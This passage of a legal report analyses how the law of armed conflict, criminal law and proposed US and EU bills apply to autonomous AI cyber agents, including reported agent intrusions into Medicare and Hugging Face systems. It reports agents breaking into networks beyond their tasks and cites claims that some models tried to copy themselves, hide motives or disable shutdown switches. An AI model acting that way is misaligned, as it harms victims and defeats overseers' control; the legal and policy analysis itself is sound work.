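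The commander therefore has to know how the agent will recognise an army terminal. A reliable list of serial numbers would work, but a criterion like "terminals with heavy traffic at night" might include a hospital's. The agent also can't use malware that spreads uncontrollably between military and civilian modems, because that would make the attack indiscriminate.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) includes all reasonably foreseeable indirect harm in this assessment, so the commander must consider what happens to patients if a hospital goes offline. Zavorotko reports that the KA-SAT operation cut off nearly 9,000 subscribers of one provider in France and stopped a German company from remotely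 monitoring more than 5,800 wind turbines. Ukrainian officials said the operation had no tactical impact because their forces had other links. If State B's army also has a backup, State A gains little from a six-hour outage, and even moderate civilian harm may be excessive.

The rule on precautions requires State A to choose feasible methods that minimise civilian harm. If blocking the army's terminals would achieve as much as shutting down the ground station, State A must block the terminals. The simplest way to ensure this is to give the agent permission only to block the terminals.

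Lawyers disagree about whether a human must make these judgements. The ICRC believes so. Jensen, in Liivoja and Väljataga's book, finds no such requirement and thinks how well the rules are applied matters, not whether a person or a machine applies them. But Jensen points out that Article 57 places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", including whoever orders an autonomous system into battle. Even if the agent chooses which terminals to disable, the commander who launched it has still decided upon the attack. The commander must therefore either limit the agent so that any attack it makes would be lawful, or have a person approve each attack.

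The Tallinn experts thought constant care required situational awareness throughout an operation. State A's team needs to see which machines the agent has entered and which terminals it is about to disable. It also has to watch for changes on the network, such as the army moving its traffic elsewhere, and for signs that the agent is behaving in unintended ways. Since nobody can read several commands a second, the team could sensibly let the agent explore by itself but make it wait for approval before it disables anything.

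Participants in the November workshop noted that a faster operation leaves fewer feasible precautions, so a commander may sometimes reasonably rely on an AI system's output without checking it. This is a good argument for a defender under attack, but a much weaker one for State A, which chose when to begin its offensive and could have studied the network weeks earlier.

**When the operation must stop.** Under Article 57(2)(b), those responsible must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. State A must stop if the agent can disable the army's terminals only by also disabling a hospital's, and the harm would be excessive. It should also suspend the operation if the agent enters a wind farm operator's network, which nobody has assessed. Nobody can cancel the attack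 if State A loses contact with the agent, so the agent needs a built-in time limit.

The agent may log a warning that no one has read yet. It is debatable whether the danger has then "become apparent", but a commander who could have arranged an alert and didn't has probably still failed to take a feasible precaution.

### A difference of degree

In September 2025, a panel led by the Lieber Institute found that AI makes states' existing obligations more complex but may not change how the law applies. Because an attack is defined by its consequences, using AI may not affect whether an operation counts as one. Most participants at a November workshop organised by the Army Cyber Institute and the Netherlands Defence Academy agreed. The dissenters thought AI was changing too fast for settled conclusions, and warned that the number and scale of operations could soon exceed states' capacity to fix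 their weaknesses.

The majority's conclusion is less reassuring about precautions than about the definition of an attack, because the workshop also found that commanders may be unable to get enough information to judge whether relying on an AI system is reasonable. The tests available for such systems are limited. Even when a rule clearly applies to an agent, it may be impossible for any commander to comply with the rule while using that agent, in which case the commander must not launch the agent.

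The ICRC has not decided whether the existing rules are enough. In July 2026 it asked governments to consider whether increasingly autonomous cyber tools require additional limits. That April, four governments and the ICRC had published draft guidance on cyber operations in war, but the guidance concentrates on current problems rather than greater autonomy. Zhou expected a final version by the end of the year.

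### Reviewing a weapon that changes

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States requires similar reviews as a matter of policy, but its Law of War Manual does not class every cyber capability as a weapon, so some agents might escape review. Bobenrieth also cites Directive 3000.09 as a source of legal review for AI systems, but that directive excludes cyber capabilities.

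A review of an agent can quickly go out of date. The agent's behaviour depends on its model, instructions, tools and permissions. An update to the model may change which routes the agent tends to take or how reliably it stops when told to, even if the military changes nothing else. If a supplier hosts the model, the military may not control when updates happen. Lawyers generally expect a new review after a significant modification, but there is no agreed test for which changes to an AI model are significant.

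Legal approval of an AI agent would soon become meaningless if the military never reviewed updates, but fully reviewing each one would be slow. The military could instead keep using the approved version and run a fixed set of tests before adopting a new one. If the new version entered a simulated hospital network that the old one had avoided, lawyers would need to review the new version.

Biller expects legal review to shift from individual operations to the design, training and testing of whole categories of capability. That suits fast operations, but it can't replace the commander's assessment. A reviewer may find that an agent can be used lawfully without knowing whether using it against a particular satellite network at a given time would be lawful.

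### War crimes without a guilty mind

An attack can break the law of armed conflict without being a war crime. Some lawyers worry that an agent could kill civilians unlawfully and leave nobody criminally responsible. The argument runs:

1. A war crime requires a guilty state of mind, usually intent and knowledge.
2. An AI agent is not a legal person and can't have a guilty mind in law.
3. The person who launched it neither wanted nor expected to harm civilians unlawfully.
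4. Therefore nobody committed a war crime.

The third premise is often false. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, people intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or know that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. A commander who tells an agent to shut down hospitals intends the shutdown, even if the agent chooses the method. Operators who discover at noon that an agent is disabling hospitals, and leave it running until evening, can't claim they didn't know it would continue.

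A commander who knew only of a modest risk is harder to convict. Article 30 probably does not cover recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. In *Galić* (2003), however, the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was enough for the crime of wilfully attacking civilians. The result may therefore depend on which court hears the case.

Command responsibility does not fully close the accountability gap. In 1946 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who had failed to control Japanese troops who committed atrocities. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions now makes superiors responsible if they knew, or had information from which they should have concluded, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and did not take feasible measures to prevent or punish it. This rule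 covers a commander who ignores signs that an officer under their command is using an agent to commit a crime. But an agent is not legally a subordinate, so the rule does not apply if no person committed a crime.

The September panel concluded that commanders must stay reasonably aware of what an agent is doing and weigh the risks of using it. A commander who fails to do so may face military discipline, but carelessness alone is usually not a war crime. The same is true when a crew carelessly fires a missile at the wrong building. Agents make such cases more common because they make more decisions without anyone's knowledge. The state is still responsible for unlawful acts attributable to it.

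### Civilians whose agents join a war

Civilians lose their protection from attack for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, an act must meet three criteria to count as direct participation:

- **Threshold of harm:** the act is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or objects.
- **Direct causation:** there is a direct causal link between the act and the harm.
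- **Belligerent nexus:** the act is specifically designed to support one party to the conflict by harming another.

The criteria and their application remain contested. The November workshop discussed how long participation lasts when a civilian launches an AI tool. Most attendees compared launching the tool to laying an improvised bomb. The civilian participates while placing the bomb, but not after leaving it, unless others know or reasonably expect that the civilian will do the same again. By the same reasoning, a hacker who launches an agent and stops controlling or overseeing it regains protection, even if the agent keeps attacking for days.

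Participants disagreed about when civilian engineers who work alongside troops lose their protection from attack. Some thought engineers lost it only while modifying or retraining a system, but others thought they lost it for as long as they were available to update the system, possibly their whole contract. Most agreed that someone could participate in the conflict from a country outside it, although attacking that person there might violate the country's sovereignty.

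Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, argue that the most autonomous agents are not comparable to a mine or bomb, because whoever lays a mine has already fixed how it will operate. In their example, a hacktivist tells a group of agents to exploit flaws in a Russian military logistics provider's network, then leaves. Because the agents choose the machines and methods, the harm does not follow in "one causal step", as the ICRC's guidance requires, and the hacktivist is not part of a joint operation with other people. The guidance would therefore treat the hacktivist's participation as indirect, like that of weapons researchers. Saito and colleagues think this result conflicts with the guidance's purpose.

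They propose a five-level scale for how much a person specified at launch, from every step of the operation to only a broad objective. They place their hacktivist at the broadest level, but the hacktivist named the target organisation, which fits their fourth level better. They accept that the existing rules can still work at that level. The workshop's comparison gives a more sensible answer here, because the hacktivist has released a weapon against a chosen enemy and no other person needs to act before it causes harm. Their objection is stronger if someone tells an agent to disrupt the enemy's fuel supply and leaves it to find a target.

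Civilians who join in this way must also obey the law. The ICRC quotes the International Criminal Court prosecutor's policy that "any person may be the perpetrator of a cyber-enabled war crime", whether or not they act for a party to the conflict. The ICRC's *From hackers to tech companies* (2025) recommends that states avoid involving civilians. A technology company's data centre that runs a military's agents may become a military objective, even if hospitals also use it.

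An intrusion that nobody ordered is different because it lacks a belligerent nexus. Suppose a trading company asks an agent to estimate State B's demand for fuel, and the agent breaks into an army depot and disables its delivery system. The company's staff did not design the act to help State A, so they keep their protection from attack. State B may see only an intrusion that helps its enemy, but under the ICRC's guidance, it must presume the staff are protected in case of doubt.

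## Proposals for holding someone accountable

Under current law, a state is responsible for an agent that one of its own organs deploys. A victim gets much less help if it can't show who deployed the agent, or if the agent belonged to a private company. Even when a state is clearly responsible, there may be no individual to punish. Lawyers and legislators have proposed many remedies, especially since the intrusions of 2026. A few would create obligations between states, others would make governments answer to their own legislatures, and the largest group would apply to companies.

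### Commitments between states

Investigators who trace an agent to a foreign army may still not know which officer launched it or what that officer expected it to do. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) separates these questions in its Tripartite Attribution Framework. Proof at one of the framework's three levels does not count as proof at another. Its terms overlap only partly with factual, political and legal attribution.

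| Level | What someone must establish | Nearest established term |
|---|---|---|
| Technical attribution | Forensic evidence shows that a system under a state's effective control carried out the operation | Mostly factual attribution |
| Operational attribution | A record of the authorisation identifies the unit or commander that configured and activated the system | Factual attribution, plus the link to a state organ that legal attribution needs |
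| Command attribution | The commander who authorised the system knew or should have known what kind of acts it would carry out, and did not take reasonable measures against unlawful use | None, because it concerns a person's criminal liability |

The framework has no counterpart to political attribution. The phrase "effective control" is also confusing here, since Malik and colleagues themselves explain that the test applies to proxies and not to a state's own organs.

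The framework would give courts and governments a common way to sort evidence, but it could make a victim's task harder, because a victim relying on Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility does not otherwise have to find the order behind an attack. Malik and colleagues consider Russia's role in NotPetya, a destructive worm released in 2017, technically established, because a US indictment traced reused code and infrastructure to Russian military intelligence. No public record shows who authorised the worm to spread beyond Ukraine. They also consider operational and command attribution unproven for Stuxnet and Volt Typhoon.

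The command level borrows from Article 28 of the Rome Statute, on command responsibility, so it faces the familiar problem that an agent can't commit a crime. As another difficulty, Malik and colleagues cite *Blaškić* (2004), in which the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal held that knowing about some risk is not enough to convict a superior. The Rome Statute's "should have known" standard is broader, but a fast agent may give its commander no warning before the harm occurs.

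Several of the same researchers propose treaty text in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026). It would make a state that authorises an autonomous cyber system responsible for harm within the limits of the authorisation, "regardless of whether a human operator was involved in any individual targeting decision". The state would have a defence if it showed that it kept enough human control over the system and that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits.

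They measure human control with a score from 0 to 1. It combines how well the state understands the system (with a weight of 0.25), can predict its actions (0.25), can override it (0.30), has time to intervene (0.10) and can audit it afterwards (0.10). The score the state has to exceed is:

0.7π + 0.3(1 − 1/R)

Here π is the probability that the target most likely to be a civilian object is one, and R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm. With R set at 15, the threshold is 0.875 when π is 0.85, and 0.98 when the target is certainly civilian. Nayak and colleagues scored eleven past operations between 0.19 and 0.66. A hypothetical, carefully governed defence system got 0.91, but three instances of a language model, scoring it separately, gave it 0.80 to 0.82. Nayak and colleagues call the weights illustrative, and no court has adopted their value for R.

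The draft's wording matters more than the numbers because it could weaken existing law. Article 4 already covers a military unit's agent when it acts outside its orders. The draft covers only harm within the authorisation and offers a defence for harm outside it. A government could therefore write a narrow authorisation, give the agent wide technical access, and blame any unexpected harm on the software.

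The US law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed a simpler approach in a 2016 article on "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which someone owes compensation. According to Nayak and colleagues, Crootof argues that autonomous weapons can do serious harm without any individual having the intent that a crime requires, so the state should be held responsible. The strictest version is liability without fault, where a state pays for the damage its agent causes even if everyone was careful.

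Space law provides a precedent for liability without fault. Under a 1972 convention, a launching state is absolutely liable for damage its space objects do on the ground, including objects that private companies launch from its territory. The Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million after a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris there in 1978. A similar rule for AI agents would spare a victim from proving intent or carelessness, but the victim would still have to prove whose agent caused the damage, whereas everyone knew whose satellite it was. The rule would also do little about espionage, where the victim often can't put a price on what it lost.

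Other proposals would rule out certain targets. The Just Security article *When AI Runs the Operations* suggests that states promise not to deploy highly autonomous agents against nuclear command, control and communications systems, because a nuclear power could misread an intrusion there. No state could check whether another was keeping this promise. The article also suggests that states affirm that the norms protecting critical infrastructure and civilian targets apply equally to agents. The infrastructure norm concerns only intentional damage, so affirming it would not cover accidents.

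An understanding between the United States and China could start with the 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their record on cyber agreements is less encouraging, since American officials accused China of breaking a 2015 promise between Presidents Obama and Xi that neither government would steal trade secrets by cyber means for commercial gain. A modest agreement to telephone the other side when an agent acts outside its instructions might be more useful than another ban, although each government would suspect the other of passing off espionage as an accident.

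### Checks inside a government

A government can also limit its own use of agents without a treaty. Just Security recommends that the United States require executive-level approval, with a documented risk assessment, before it uses the most capable agents in high-risk offensive operations. The assessment would show what officials knew before launch, which matters under many legal rules. But nobody can list in advance every step an agent will take, and the government would both write the assessment and decide who may read it.

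Nayak and colleagues would require legislative approval for any deployment of an autonomous cyber weapon whose permitted targets include civilian ones. In wartime, deliberately attacking a civilian object would be unlawful even with that approval. They also propose adding an independent AI specialist and a specialist in the law of armed conflict to each weapon review panel, and having states deposit the findings with the International Committee of the Red Cross within 90 days of the weapon being ready.

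Malik and colleagues propose that the government notify the legislature of offensive autonomous operations that could affect civilian infrastructure, rather than seek a vote on them. Within 72 hours of authorising an operation, the government would have to tell a committee with access to secret material what the targets were and what side effects it foresaw. It would also have to confirm that it had assessed proportionality and established who was deploying and commanding the system. The committee could question the officials who did the review, because a false account is harder to maintain under questioning than on paper. It would then publish a redacted finding.

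When Malik and colleagues examined oversight bodies in six democracies, they found that at most one, the US intelligence committees, could lawfully receive such a notice today. The laws that let these bodies see secrets often withhold current operations from them:

- **Britain:** the committee may consider an operation only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is not part of anything ongoing.
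- **Australia:** the law excludes particular operations, whether past, current or proposed.
- **France:** the law withholds ongoing operations and the instructions that authorised them.
- **Germany:** the committee oversees the intelligence services but not the armed forces' cyber units.
- **India:** the defence committee has no legal right to secret operational briefings.

Canada has a better model. A minister can block a review of an ongoing operation but must give reasons, and the block ends when the operation does. Malik and colleagues would add a duty to hand over the authorisation at the start.

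Malik and colleagues make American oversight look weaker than it is by contrasting quarterly briefings on military cyber operations with a 48-hour rule for missions to kill or capture particular people. Section 395 of Title 10 already requires written notice to the defence committees within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation. Their proposal would still change the law by counting from authorisation rather than from the operation, though an agent can finish a lot of work in the 72 hours it allows. They want authorisation to trigger the duty because a government could avoid one that arose only after an internal finding on who was in command.

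For companies that join the US programme against foreign criminal groups, Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* proposes eight guardrails on the use of AI:

1. Test the systems in realistic simulated networks.
2. Have senior officials certify that a system is fit for use and political leaders that it is appropriate, and notify Congress of each decision and the reasons.
3. Monitor the systems in real time.
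4. Build in ways to restrict them or shut them down, and train operators to use these.
5. Keep detailed, tamper-proof logs.
6. Allow only targets where the benefit clearly outweighs the risk.
7. Increase the penalties for negligence, recklessness and breach of contract.
8. Report to Congress any operation that exceeds its limits, with as much public disclosure as possible.

Under the 72-hour scheme, legislators learn what the government planned but not what the agent then did. The eighth guardrail would fill that gap. But the federal centre overseeing the programme would be reporting on its own failures, and a foreign hospital would have no right to see the log if a contractor's agent wiped its server.

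### Reporting and shutdown duties for companies

OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose its agents' intrusions, according to *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026). Transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois require AI developers to report only "critical safety incidents". These are incidents that kill or injure more than 50 people, do $1 billion in damage, or involve deception that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The Medicare breach fell far below the thresholds for harm.

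The AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill, would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days. The department would have to notify Congress of the most serious incidents within 48 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. A reporting deadline helps only once someone has noticed the incident, and OpenAI took 54 days to notice the Medicare breach.

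Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have also introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to slow, suspend or shut down advanced models in an emergency. Companies would also have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records, including model weights and telemetry, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Penalties could reach $20 million a day. Semafor raises the objection that capable models may resist, and reports that some have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives or disable the switch. In the Australian breaches, nobody would have known to use the switch, so the duty to preserve records might have been more useful.

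Another bill would help organisations see what agents are doing. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). It would require NIST, the US standards agency, to write security standards within a year. According to Forkast, these would cover inventories of agents, continuous checks on their actions, tamper-proof logs and records that tie each agent to its developer and vendor. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the government would press its contractors to meet them. The records could help investigators when an agent belongs to a lawful company, but a spy running a private copy of an open-weight model would not keep them.

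In September, California's governor signed two laws. Under one, the state will designate independent organisations to assess new frontier models, and the other creates a register of AI auditors. The deadlines are January 2028 and January 2029. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) notes that neither law requires a shutdown capability. The assessments concern models released on the market, but the agent that entered the Medicare portal ran on an unreleased model.

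### Hacking laws that require intent

The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the Justice Department's policy that prosecutors must be ready to prove the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI knew that its agent was in the Medicare portal. Australia's Criminal Code poses a similar obstacle, since its basic offence of unauthorised access requires intent and knowledge.

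Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the reports on OpenAI's agents would read like an indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". Prosecution is difficult because the law treats the two differently. American courts can convict a company for what its employees do at work by treating an employee's intent as the company's, but an agent has no legal intent to attribute to the company. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), a federal appeals court took a similar view that an agent can't violate hacking law, but its user might.

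Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, told Johnson that after several such incidents a company can no longer say it didn't know its agents could hack. That argument is strong for a charge of carelessness but weaker under the present Act, because knowing that agents sometimes break in is different from knowing that one is breaking in. Employees who saw an agent inside a stranger's server and left it running would be at much greater legal risk. Leonard Bailey, former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, would not bring a charge under the Act as it stands.

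Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to amend the Act. Graham (2026) reports in Nextgov's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators' AI Agent Accountability Act would create criminal and civil liability for those who operate or develop agents. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), operators would be liable if they knew their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss. Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

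Every developer of a frontier model knows the model can hack, so a developer's liability would depend almost entirely on what counts as "reasonable". A court might expect a company to monitor its own tests, but it is less clear what a developer should do about strangers who download its model. Under the operator's test, a court would have to decide whose recklessness counts, because software can't be reckless in the legal sense.

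Hawley's position puts him at odds with the White House and much of the Republican party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, cites experts who doubt that existing US law covers rogue agents. Two other proposals would make suing easier. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would class AI systems as products so people they harm could bring product liability claims. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would help third parties sue developers.

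In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti compared the developers' position to owning a tiger and leaving its cage unlocked. Under the common law, a tiger's owner is usually liable for the harm it causes even if the cage was locked. If the same rule applied to agents, victims would not have to prove that a developer's safeguards were inadequate, but good safeguards would do less to protect developers from liability. Neither this rule nor one that requires proof of carelessness helps if victims don't sue. Hugging Face decided not to sue OpenAI, and a government that has lost a few weeks of staff time to an investigation may decide the same.

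### The European debate

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after the recent incidents and interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left. One gap is harm caused during testing, before a company has sold anything. The EU's revised product liability rules cover software, but they apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and only natural persons can claim. An agency therefore could not use them to claim compensation if a test agent entered its portal.

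The withdrawn directive would have let a court order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system. If the company refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. This rule would suit AI agents well, but a new version would have to cover general-purpose agents that are being tested, since a tool for researching medicine spending might not count as high-risk.

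Csernatoni and Pawlak focus more on prevention. They want the EU to monitor agents in real time, invest in AI defences and depend less on American frontier models. OpenAI's agents went unnoticed for weeks, and monitoring might have caught them sooner. But it would not establish who is liable, and a European model could act in unintended ways just as easily.

### Three test cases

The table shows what the leading proposals would have done if they had been in force.

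| Proposal | GTG-1002 | Medicare breach | Military agent that exceeds its orders | Who holds the key evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational and command attribution | No change | Does not apply | Could identify the officer | The deploying state |
| State liability without fault | No change unless someone proves China's role | Little damage to pay for, even if it covered companies | Compensation for the victim | The victim, once it has traced the agent |
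| Notice to the legislature | No suitable body in China | Does not apply | A record of the approved targets | The deploying state |
| Seven-day incident report | Perhaps an earlier report to Washington | Washington informed weeks earlier | Does not apply | The company |
| Hawley-Murphy bill | Possible case against Anthropic | No need to prove intent | Aimed at companies | Mostly the company |

In the GTG-1002 campaign, people chose the targets and approved the main steps, so a prosecutor would have little trouble proving intent. It would be harder to identify the operators and, if they are in China, to bring them to court. The Hawley-Murphy bill could have let prosecutors pursue Anthropic instead, by arguing that its safeguards were not reasonable. The threat of prosecution might have led Anthropic to improve those safeguards, but it might also have made the company less willing to publish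 its report, without which the public would know almost nothing about the campaign. A seven-day reporting deadline, if it covered misuse by customers, would have required Anthropic to file a first report before it finished the ten days it spent mapping the campaign.

**The Australian breaches.** OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion on 11 August. If the seven-day reporting deadline ran from discovery, the Commerce Department would have known by 18 August, about three weeks before Australia did. Australia would still have depended on Washington to tell it, so a useful amendment would require companies to notify the victim as well. The reports would also affect due diligence, because a government that kept receiving them could hardly deny knowing about ongoing intrusions.

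The Hawley-Murphy test would have changed the legal question most. Prosecutors could have asked why OpenAI gave live internet access to a model without its usual safeguards, and whether the company ignored employees' warnings. They would still have had to show damage or loss, and there was little of either beyond the cost of investigating.

**A military agent that exceeds its orders.** Suppose a cyber unit has approval to target a health ministry's network, and its agent also disables a hospital. The state is already responsible for the agent's conduct, but the draft treaty might let it escape that responsibility. Real-time monitoring and a working shutdown control are the proposals most likely to have prevented this. Notifying the legislature would at least leave a record outside the executive that the hospital was never an approved target. However, legislators might never learn that the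 agent had disabled the hospital unless the government also had to report departures from the plan.

Tamper-proof logs don't solve the evidence problem by themselves, because they show only that nobody has altered a record and don't give the victim access to it. The disclosure rule in the withdrawn European directive would do more, because it would put defendants who withheld evidence at a legal disadvantage. In disputes between states, *Corfu Channel* might allow a tribunal to draw inferences from withheld logs, but this would help only a victim that had already traced the agent to a state that had accepted the tribunal's jurisdiction.
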